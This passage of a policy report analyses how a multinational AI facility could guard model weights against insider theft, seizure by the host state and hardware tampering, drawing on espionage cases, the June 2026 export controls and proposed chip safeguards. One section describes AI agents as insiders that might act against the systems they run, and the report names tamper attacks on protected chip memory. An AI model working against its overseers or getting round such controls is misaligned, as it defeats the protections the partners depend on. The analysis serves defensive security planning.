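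Nobody at Los Alamos caught Fuchs. American codebreakers identified him in 1949 from old Soviet messages, and he confessed in January 1950. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb of much the same design as the one developed at Los Alamos. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, of which he served nine before moving to East Germany. His arrest also damaged talks on renewing nuclear cooperation between the United States and Britain, which had vouched for him.

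The case of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, is closer to a joint facility in peacetime. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had agreed in 1970 to jointly develop centrifuges for enriching uranium, through a company called URENCO. Khan joined one of its Dutch subcontractors in 1972. His security clearance was limited, but in late 1974, after he had offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, he spent 16 days at the enrichment plant in Almelo, helping to translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge.

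A colleague, Frits Veerman, noticed classified drawings at Khan's home and reported his suspicions. In October 1975 Khan's employer moved him to less sensitive work, but in December he left for Pakistan with designs and lists of suppliers. Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economics minister, said decades later that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to monitor him. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court threw out the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. Pakistan used the designs to enrich uranium and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

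URENCO's centrifuge business later supplied plants in the United States and France with sealed units, an arrangement known as a "black box". The customer runs the plant and keeps the enriched uranium but has no access to the machines' design. Far fewer people could therefore steal the design, as Khan did, though the manufacturer's own engineers still know how the centrifuges work. For a model, the nearest equivalent would be sealed hardware that answers queries without revealing the weights.

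Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice, his work on software for supercomputing data centres gave him access to confidential information about their hardware and software. The department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says that he copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips and systems on which Google trains its models, but he is not known to have taken any weights. During that period he was also negotiating a senior job with one Chinese company and founding another.

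Google questioned him in December 2023 about a later upload. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that he said he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google's security staff received a tip about his business activities in Beijing and, as The Wire China reports, searched his laptop's logs and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before.

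In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, each carrying up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought this exceeded the standard range of zero to six months.

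Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria as having described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If that is accurate, even a poorly organized theft went unnoticed for a year and a half at one of the world's richest technology companies, and a thief backed by an intelligence service would presumably be harder to detect.

In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted online the weights of an unreleased model from Mistral, a French AI company. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that they were genuine and blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access, rather than Mistral's own staff. The copy carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace it but could not undo the leak. Mensch took the leak lightly and suggested that the user credit the company.

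The leaked Mistral model was an older one, so the damage was small. RAND still cites the leak, along with the 2023 leak of Meta's first Llama model, as evidence that developers have irreversibly lost leading models. The Mistral leak is most relevant to Belfield's licensed holders, because the facility could guard its own copy perfectly and still lose the weights if a bored or enthusiastic employee at one of the 27 licensees leaked them.

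### AI agents with access

Some of the facility's insiders may be AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An agent that helps run a training cluster may need the same passwords as an engineer, but it cannot be vetted in the same way. Requiring a second agent's approval adds little if both are copies of the same model, since whatever misleads one may mislead the other. Gekker and colleagues warn that agents may act against the systems they work in. The experts they consulted ranked detailed control of what each agent may do among the most important tasks in AI security. They ranked preparing for AI systems that attack the computers they run on among the most cost-effective. As a precaution, a joint facility could deny agents access to readable weights unless people from several partner states had approved the task.

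### Pairs, compartments and vetting

AI Frontiers reports that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013. A joint facility could require the two to come from different partner states. A government that wanted the weights would then have to recruit or deceive a foreigner as well as order its own engineer to help.

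Without the rule on nationality, if the facility picked pairs at random from 27 people, three from each founder, any given person would work with a compatriot on one shift in 13 on average. A government could wait for such a shift. The facility might also pair someone from a Five Eyes country with someone from one of the other four founders, because the Five Eyes agencies already work closely together. This would still allow 180 of the 351 possible pairs.

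Both members of the pair have to understand what is happening on the screen. A guard who cannot read the commands cannot tell whether they are legitimate, and even an expert may stop paying attention after a year of uneventful shifts. Yet the method suits weights better than other secrets. Fuchs could have described the bomb's design from memory, but nobody can memorise 2 terabytes. A pair that controls every machine and every drive has a fair chance of keeping the weights in the building, even if engineers leave knowing the facility's training methods.

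Compartments can slow that second kind of leak by giving each person only the information their job requires. They tend to fail when exceptions are made, as when Khan's employer needed a translator and cared more about his German than his clearance. Compartments also make the work harder, since an engineer looking for a fault in a training run may need to see several parts of the system, and safety testers may need to look inside the whole model. The partners should also avoid giving each state its own compartment, though it might look fair, because each government's staff would then have nobody from another country to watch them.

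Joint vetting would let the partners check one another's nominees. It might have helped with Fuchs, because an American review of his British file could have raised the question of his communism before he reached Los Alamos. But governments would be reluctant to share such files, because details of a scientist's debts and love affairs are useful to anyone who wants to recruit that scientist as a spy. AI Frontiers notes that a standard American check can also take months or even years. It adds that, by some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers come originally from China. Turning them all away would lose the facility much of the available talent, but checking them properly would require records that Beijing might not provide.

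Vetting is most useful against spies for outside states, because they have a connection to hide. It offers little protection against an engineer whose only connection is to the partner that openly sent them. The facility has to guard against that engineer mostly by having staff from different partners work in pairs and by controlling the machines.

### Making the sending state pay

The partners could also punish the state that sent the thief by revoking its access to the model, its share of the project and its right to send staff. To deter a government that weighs gains against losses, the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it must exceed the value of the theft.

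Suppose that a copy is worth $2.3 billion to a partner, roughly a ninth of the cost of the training cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028. Suppose also that the partners have a 50% chance of detecting the theft and, if they do, a 40% chance of proving that the government ordered it. These percentages are invented. The penalty would have to exceed

2.3 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = $11.5 billion.

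The Ding case suggests that proof may be the harder part. Prosecutors had the files, his company's papers and his application to a Chinese state talent programme, but the judge found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government when he took the files.

The treaty could avoid the problem by making each state responsible for any theft by people it had nominated, whether or not it gave the order. In the example, the necessary penalty would fall to $4.6 billion. Governments would also have a strong reason to choose their nominees carefully and watch them afterwards. But an innocent state would sometimes pay the penalty for a theft by a criminal, or by an engineer whom another country's spies had recruited. A partner might also arrange such a theft to get a rival expelled.

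The state would also have to pay the penalty. The partners could collect deposits in advance, but $4.6 billion is twice each founder's assumed share of the cluster, and few parliaments would agree to deposit that much. Expulsion costs nothing to arrange, but a state that has just stolen the weights needs the project less than before. The United States would hold 52% of the votes under Forethought's plan, so if it were the accused state, the penalty would have to follow automatically from an independent tribunal's finding.

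Even then, the other partners might not want to enforce it for long. In April 1979 the United States cut off most aid to Pakistan over the enrichment programme that Khan had built. In December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help. By 1981 it was offering Pakistan a $3.2 billion package of economic and military aid, even though Khan's centrifuges were still running.

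## Can the host state be stopped from seizing the weights?

The state that hosts the machines can act openly, whereas a partner that has one of its engineers steal the weights must keep the theft secret. The host can send in troops and run the model for itself, or order the staff to stop serving everyone else. Forethought's plan would put half the data centres in the United States, which has at least twice cut allies off from a technology they had helped build or come to rely on, in 1946 and in June 2026.

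### How Britain lost access to the bomb

In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in Quebec to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They also agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. A year later they added that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both agreed to end it. Britain sent dozens of scientists to the Manhattan Project, including about two dozen to Los Alamos.

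Both agreements were secret, and few members of Congress knew of them when Congress debated peacetime control of atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, made it a crime to pass restricted nuclear information to any foreign country, with no exception for Britain. Roosevelt was dead by then, and American officials could not find their copy of the second agreement, which someone had misfiled among naval papers. Senator Brien McMahon, the act's sponsor, reportedly told Churchill years later that he would not have proposed it if he had known of the agreements. A public treaty would have been harder to overlook, although a later act of Congress can override a treaty in US domestic law.

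Britain still had some leverage, because it was buying uranium from the Belgian Congo jointly with the United States and had a claim to half of it. In January 1948 it gave the Americans all the Congo's ore for two years and dropped its right to be consulted before they used the bomb. In return it received information on a short list of subjects, which did not include weapon design.

By then the British government had secretly decided to build its own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested the weapon off Australia in October 1952, six years after the act. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and needed American help much less.

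Partners shut out of a joint AI facility would also take home what their engineers had learned. They would still need chips and electricity, and a six-year delay is very long in AI. GPT-3 was the leading language model six years before the end of 2026.

### The export controls of June 2026

In the second cut-off, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company switched off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier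 model.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic had opened Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, to the public a few days earlier. It offered Mythos 5 only to approved organisations, mainly for finding security flaws in software. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had access, including energy, water, health and telecommunications operators. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* puts the number of organisations at around 50. Clubic's list of countries includes Australia, Germany, Japan and South Korea, all founders in Forethought's plan.

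The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the government said a trusted partner had discovered the method, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and neither side has explained what technical changes persuaded the government to relent.

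On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that the Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

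The shutdown came three days before G7 leaders met at Évian in France. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that they discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, and that French President Macron warned nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that he called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI. The summit ended without a deal on access, and Clubic reports that the US government turned down a request for a bilateral exemption.

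The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that European researchers drew opposite conclusions. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted European countries to invest together in their own models and chips, as they did in aircraft with Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

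A similar order would do more damage at a joint facility. The partners' engineers would be foreign nationals, so the order would lock them out of the American sites and remove one member of every mixed-nationality pair guarding the weights. The order might also affect sites abroad. In June the shutdown extended to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, which operates from data centres in many countries. If an American contractor ran the project's European site, that contractor would probably obey the order. Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models or to a competitor's, but partners that had promised not to train frontier models elsewhere might have no comparable alternative.

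A government can also restrict access without a formal order. In September, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had not received the new model to test before its release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later reported that Washington had asked American companies to withhold their models from the institute, then dropped the request after a British minister lobbied against it.

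Technical barriers cannot force a host to keep serving its partners, but they might stop it from using the model alone, which would make shutting the others out much less attractive. In June the American government was able to give the model back to American organisations first, which it could not have done if the machines had needed the allies' consent to run.

### Kill switches stop machines

Forethought would fit the data centres with kill switches that every founder's leadership could use. The simplest kind turns the machines off when it receives a signal, but a host could block the signal by cutting the cable. A safer design makes the chips stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think the chips' firmware (built-in software) could be modified to require occasional authorisation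 from a manufacturer or regulator. If the founders issued the authorisation instead, cutting the cable would eventually stop the machines.

How often the chips need permission matters. Suppose the 10,000 chips in the earlier example need it once a week, and the host seizes them just after a renewal. At up to 5 million tokens a second, they could still produce

5 × 10⁶ × 604,800 ≈ 3 × 10¹² tokens

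before they stopped, about a fifth as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3. Daily renewals would reduce this to 430 billion tokens, but then a day's fault in the network could shut down the model for everyone.

No practical interval is short enough to prevent copying. A one-trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second. The host could then run it on 16 H100 chips that lack the switch, and the United States had the equivalent of more than a million H100s in 2025.

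If any founder could stop the facility alone, the switch might also cause trouble between friends. With an invented 2% chance that each of nine founders will use it without good reason in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.17, or 17%.

Requiring two or three founders to agree would make this less likely, but would give a host more time to act while they consulted.

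The switch would be much more useful if it also destroyed the decryption key. The machines could keep the key only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The host would then be left with an encrypted file that two thirds of the founders would have to unlock again. This works only if the host doesn't already have a readable copy, so the weights have to stay hidden from whoever operates the machines while the model is running.

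### Confidential computing assumes a friendly landlord

Confidential computing is meant to hide the weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how current chips create a protected area whose memory the machine's operating system cannot read. The hardware also produces a signed report on the software loaded at launch. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature remotely before sending anything secret.

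At a joint facility, the founders could agree on a version of the software that answers queries but has no command for exporting the weights. When a machine started up, it would send each founder its signed report. The founders' computers would check that the report came from a genuine chip running the agreed version, then send their shares of the key into the protected area. There the machine would combine the shares and decrypt the model. If the host changed the software, the report would no longer match and the other founders would withhold their shares.

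This protects against a host that controls the software, but a host state also has the hardware. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about how developers train and run large models, makes the usual assumptions that the attacker controls the host machine, the chips work as their makers claim, and nobody tampers with them physically. These assumptions are reasonable for a company renting machines from a cloud provider that wants to keep its customers, but they leave out much of what a government could do to a data centre on its own territory.

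Researchers showed in 2025 that such tampering is practical. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone with access to a machine placed a device between its processor and memory and extracted secrets from the protected area. The weakness comes from how current processors encrypt memory, and fixing it requires new hardware. If the stolen secret is the key that signs a chip's reports, a fake machine could pass the founders' checks and receive the model, so a host might need to break into only one machine.

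*TEE Anchor* points out that tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because an intruder has to reach the machine. But the guards at a joint facility might work for the host, so they might not keep the host out.

Gekker and colleagues warn of a risk besides physical attacks. Even advanced confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a fault in any one of them may expose the weights. They also note that most current work protects models in use rather than in training. A training run saves intermediate versions of the model, and a host that seized one late in the run could finish the training itself. The founders would therefore need to protect the weights for months before the model was finished.

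### The secure weight module is still a proposal

Gekker and colleagues do not think confidential computing was built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. They propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights, do all the computing on them and release only the answers. It would have no operating system and only the few functions needed to run a model, leaving attackers much less to exploit.

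| Part of the module | Purpose | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed enclosure | Detects intruders and erases the secrets inside | Current standards do not explicitly cover attacks by states |
| Chip for inference only | Runs the model but has no general commands that could copy it | It is far more complex than the chips in today's sealed devices |
| Divided memory | Keeps a write-once store of weights apart from inputs and outputs | The design must also prevent leaks through timing |
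| Independent monitor | Raises an alarm if the chip does anything it should not | It must recognise every invalid operation |
| Narrow interface | Lets only answers out | Enough answers can be used to train a similar model |
| Certificates and keys | Prove that a module is genuine before it receives the weights | Someone must hold the keys and update the device safely |

Banks already use sealed devices to protect encryption keys. Cryptographers have spent decades establishing which operations those devices can safely perform, but no equivalent work exists for AI models. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that developing resistance to state-level tampering would take 18 months to four years, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production. They want the module to run models less than 10% slower than an ordinary chip.

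Heat is another problem, because AI chips get much hotter than the hardware engineers usually seal. A single H100 can draw 700 watts, about as much as a small microwave oven. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that the enclosure would have to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in.

A large model would also need several modules. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would need 13 if each module had the 80 gigabytes of memory in an H100. Breaking into one would yield only about a thirteenth of the weights, but all 13 would probably have the same design, so a host that learned how to open one could open the rest.

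An earthquake or a technician's mistake could set off the tamper alarm and cause a module to erase its weights. The founders would therefore want a backup, which they could encrypt under the divided key and store in several countries. If the host attacked the modules and they all erased their weights, the other founders could use the backup to restore the model elsewhere, but they would need enough chips outside the host's territory to run it.

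Engineers would still train the model on other machines and then load it into the module, and the host could take the weights at either stage. Even so, Gekker and colleagues suggest that such modules could support international agreements by letting states check promises about who has access to a model. If anyone can build the modules, they would suit a joint facility's finished models better than anything else described here.

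### A sealed processor that enforces the rules

Petrie and Aarne propose controlling what AI chips may do through a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each chip has a second processor that checks the chip's work against agreed rules, and a sealed enclosure protects both from tampering. At a joint facility, one rule might allow the chips to run the shared model only while enough founders approve.

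The founders could change the rules later, for example when one of them left the project. The processor would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had authorised it, so the host could not rewrite the rules alone, even if it held every chip in the building.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish secret cheating from open defiance. If a state wants to cheat in secret, an enclosure that shows when it has been tampered with may be enough to deter it, because inspectors will find the damage. A host that has just sent troops into a data centre doesn't care about leaving evidence. To stop it, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently before anyone can bypass the rules or extract the keys. This kind of enclosure is harder to build, and a false alarm is much more expensive.

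They set a target of large-scale use by 2027, but their own estimate for building the processor into AI chips implies a later date. They allow one to four years to change the leading designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make the old ones useless at the frontier. Even if a manufacturer had started when they published in April 2025, the minimum of 3.7 years would have run to the end of 2028. A joint facility could skip the second stage by buying only new chips, but the host would still have its old chips and could run the model on them if it obtained the weights.

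Adding the processor to existing chips would be quicker. One way is to replace the network card, through which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours, with a version that enforces the rules. But an added part may be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip it controls than a built-in one.

The cost might be acceptable. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers could tolerate a data centre costing 5% more to satisfy regulation, or 20% more with strong political backing. That would be about $1 billion or $4 billion for the $20.6 billion cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028. Forethought's eight other founders might think $1 billion is a reasonable price for protection from the ninth, but the ninth would have 52% of the votes on whether to spend it.

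### Who makes the chips and who checks them

All of these devices rely on their makers being honest. Nvidia and other American companies currently design most of the chips used to train frontier models. The United States depends on its allies to manufacture them, but the signatures that prove a chip is genuine usually lead back to an American company.

That company would have great power over the founders' checks. Washington might order it to certify a machine that leaked the weights, and the other founders' computers would accept the false report. Washington could also order it to withdraw its certificates from machines in Canada or Germany. Software that required valid certificates would then not load the model there, and a safeguard meant to restrain the United States would shut out its partners. Anthropic's compliance within hours in June suggests how quickly an American company might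 act on such an order.

Gekker and colleagues mention that in confidential computing the manufacturer controls the keys by default, and that secure weight modules may need a different arrangement. The founders could require two certificates, one from the chip's maker and one from a body in another founding state, and keep copies of the checking service in several countries. They could also have different countries make the lock and the chip. Petrie and Aarne's network card suits this approach because an independent manufacturer may be able to produce it without much help from Nvidia. A Japanese or Dutch company could make the card, and the United States would have to trust that company in turn.

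Inspection can help, but it has limits. Engineers usually have to destroy a chip to examine its inner layers, so they can only take samples. Suppose the host has secretly altered 16 of a facility's 10,000 chips, enough to hold one copy of the model. If inspectors take apart 300 chosen at random, the chance that they miss every altered chip is about

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61, or 61%.

Inspectors would have to destroy about 1,700 chips, a sixth of the facility's total, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one compromised chip. If the maker has hidden a weakness in the design itself, every chip has it and one sample would be enough, but inspectors would have to recognise the weakness among tens of billions of transistors. Petrie and Aarne want the rule-enforcing processor's design to be open partly so that outsiders can look for such weaknesses. That processor can be far simpler than the AI chip it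 supervises, which makes it easier to check.

Inspectors also have to keep checking after the chips arrive, because the host can tamper with a chip that arrived intact. Staff from other founding states would need to be present whenever anyone opened a server, but an order like the one of June 2026 could send them home within hours. The founders could agree that the machines will stop if the foreign inspectors miss a daily report, so that the host would have to choose between letting the inspectors stay and losing the model.

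### Coded locks on American bombs in Europe

The United States has faced the opposite problem with its nuclear weapons in Europe, where it has to keep the host countries from using them without its consent. In late 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases and found West German aircraft on alert, carrying American bombs and guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Nobody can arm a locked bomb without the code, and later versions disable themselves after several wrong attempts. American bombs are still thought to be at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey.

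These locks have several advantages over anything the founders of a joint facility could install. American laboratories design and make them, so the host does not know how they work. American troops guard the vaults. A bomb can also deter an enemy without ever being unlocked, while a model has to be unlocked to be useful.

The owner of a seized bomb can also hope to recover it. After the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut outside power to the Incirlik air base, where the United States reportedly kept about 50 bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander. If someone had seized a bomb, the lock would have given the Americans time to recover or destroy it. But if a host has copied the weights, it still has the copy after the owner recovers the machines.

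The founders could put the machines in a smaller state and have troops from several countries guard them. Canada, for example, could not easily defy the other eight founders. But the United States would have to accept having its most valuable model abroad, and Forethought's decision to place half the data centres in the United States suggests that the country would be unlikely to agree. It might prefer to keep the data centres at home and let Dutch or Korean soldiers guard them, although Congress seems unlikely to welcome foreign troops.

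People who work with locks also have reasons to get around them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that for years the US Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks would not delay a launch. The Air Force denies it. Engineers whose model stops whenever a founder's computer fails to respond would also be tempted to find a shortcut, even without an order from their government.

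The closest precedent is Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, but Moscow kept control of the codes. Many analysts thought Ukrainian engineers could eventually have bypassed the locks. The delay gave Russia and the United States time to bargain, and Ukraine gave up the last warheads in 1996 in exchange for reactor fuel, money and security assurances, which Russia later broke. A good lock on the weights might give the founders a similar delay, but they would have to use it to put pressure on the United States, which Ukraine's neighbours and creditors never had to do.

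## What is a copy worth to the state that has it?

Security that delays the theft of a model's weights for six months is valuable if the model is still ahead of its rivals by then, and nearly worthless if anyone can already download a better one. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI in the United States, warned of "massive potential rewards for model theft" when the leading models already cost over $100 million to train. A copy is worth less than the training cost to most holders, because they also need chips to run the model and can't build the next one from the weights alone. It may be worth more to a state that wants a few answers the custodian would refuse to give.

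### One copy and a thousand

Mistral Large 4 makes a good example because the French company has published the weights and disclosed the size of the training cluster. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for any one token. The model is a "mixture of experts", a design that splits much of the network into parts and uses only a few of them at a time. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it has 128 such experts and uses four of them at each step, along with one shared expert. A token therefore takes about

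2 × 52 billion ≈ 10¹¹ operations,

a twentieth of what it would take if all the parameters were active. But the chips have to keep every expert in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

Memory determines how many chips are needed to run a copy. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* puts the weights file at about 610 gigabytes, compressed to four bits per parameter, and reports that Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips to run it. A B200 has up to 192 gigabytes of memory, so four can hold the file with room left for users' conversations. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* gives four to eight chips, depending on the compression.

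The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reports that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, which belong to the same generation. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives 4,000 chips and a training time of about two months. The table uses the lower chip count and assumes that each copy runs separately and that a chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network.

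| | Chips needed | Compared with the training cluster | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 4–8 | 0.1–0.2% | $200,000–400,000 |
| A thousand copies | 4,000–8,000 | 105–211% | $200–400 million |

Almost any government could afford to run one copy of Mistral Large 4. To run a thousand, it would need at least as many chips as Mistral used to train the model. But Mistral's cluster was unusually small, and a joint facility's would be far larger. At $50,000 a chip, the $20.6 billion cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028 would have about 400,000 chips. A thousand copies of Mistral Large 4 would use 1–2% of them, and a thousand copies of a model ten times the size would use 10–20%.

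One copy can serve many people at once. If 100 people are using it, their tokens will between them call on nearly all the experts, so the chips have to read almost the whole file from memory to produce one token for each person. Four B200s can read about 32 terabytes a second, so this takes at least

610 ÷ 32,000 ≈ 0.019 seconds.

Each person could receive about 50 tokens a second, faster than anyone reads, and the copy would produce 5,000 a second in total. Other delays make real systems somewhat slower. Four chips could serve a small ministry but could not do the work of a whole civil service.

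### What the file leaves out

A holder also needs software to spread the model over several chips and handle many requests together. This software is easy to get for published models. NVIDIA says that two widely used serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, had instructions for running DeepSeek V4 on the day of its release. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes similar preparations by Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model of the same name, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot worked with companies that would run the model and with the maintainers of open-source software to settle technical details.

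If the joint facility's model had an unusual design, a thief would have to steal the code as well or work out from the weights file how the model's parts fit together. That might delay a competent team by weeks, but it probably wouldn't stop one. A partner's engineers, who had helped build the model, might need only days.

It is much harder to learn from the weights how to make a better model. Moonshot AI published more than most companies do. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company released a detailed technical report and three of its training tools along with the weights. But Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that the company kept the training data private, so others can't reproduce the model from scratch. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no training code, paper or description of the data for Mistral's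 previous large model, although anyone could download its weights.

The weights also contain no record of the experiments that failed, which may have taken the developer more time than the ones that worked. A copy is therefore worth more to a partner, whose engineers already know the training methods, than to an outside thief.

### How fast a copy ages

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 to users on 6 October 2026, trained the model for three more weeks, and published the improved weights on 29 October. Mistral reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, rose from 28% to 41%, while the model used 30% fewer tokens. A thief who had taken the preview weights would have had a model that could do only about two thirds as many of these tasks as the one Mistral published.

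The improvement was uneven, though. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the preview scored 50 on a cybersecurity index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Mistral reports a score of 51 for the published version. The stolen preview would still have been nearly as good as the published version for finding and fixing software flaws.

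Older models also become expensive to run compared with newer ones. In the same October comparison, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, in a version apparently dating from August, scored 36 on a general index and cost $0.67 per task. The company's newer V4.1 Flash, with about a third as many parameters, scored 39 and cost $0.27. Someone who had stolen V4 Pro would have been better off downloading V4.1 Flash and using that instead.

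A copy is worth stealing only while it is better than the best model that anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Both estimates are based on test scores, and the gap may be wider in ordinary work. In blind comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred code by Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, to code by Mistral Large 4 in 78% of cases. Developers also replace closed models quickly. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 about three months after releasing it.

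A rough price for a copy follows from its lead and the number of chips available to run it. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* lists Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier closed model, at $25 per million tokens of output, while Mistral charges $2.10 for Large 4. If the difference reflects how much better the closed model is, each million tokens from a stolen copy is worth $22.90 more than the same amount from the open model. A copy producing 5,000 tokens a second makes 432 million a day, so over a lead of 90 days it would be worth

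432 × 22.90 × 90 ≈ $890,000.

A thousand copies in use day and night would be worth about $890 million, well below the $2.3 billion that a ninth share of the 2028 cluster would cost. This estimate leaves out what users pay for input, and market prices do not capture what a military secret is worth. Still, it shows that the same file can be worth a thousand times more to a state with plenty of chips than to a state with four chips.

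Models become outdated quickly because many companies are racing to train better ones, and a joint facility is meant to slow that race. If its members stopped outsiders from training frontier models, a stolen copy could stay ahead for years. So the more the agreement slowed the race, the more carefully the partners would have to guard the weights.

### Could a copy help to build its successor?

A short lead could matter much more if the model can do AI research. The state could use the stolen copy to write code, run experiments and design the next model, and might have a better model by the time the copy was out of date.

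Companies already use models to train other models. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large-scale process for generating artificial examples of models carrying out tasks, which Moonshot AI used in the later stages of training. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek relies heavily on distilling its own models in the later stages of V4's training. Someone with a stolen frontier model could use it to train their own model in the same way.

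The evidence that models can lead such work comes largely from the companies that sell them. Mistral claims that Large 4 can work alone on tasks that used to take people several days. Neurohive writes that in 48 hours, without human help, Kimi K3 designed a prototype chip for running language models, which normally takes a team of engineers months. The chip produced more than 8,700 tokens a second, but only in simulation. This is impressive engineering if the account is accurate, but the task had fixed targets for size and speed, which research into new training methods often lacks.

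Faster research would also run into the shortage of chips. Imagine that a new model takes twelve months, six of them spent on work that people or AI agents can do and six on waiting for experiments and training runs. If the stolen model makes the first kind of work three times as fast, the project takes

6 ÷ 3 + 6 = 8 months.

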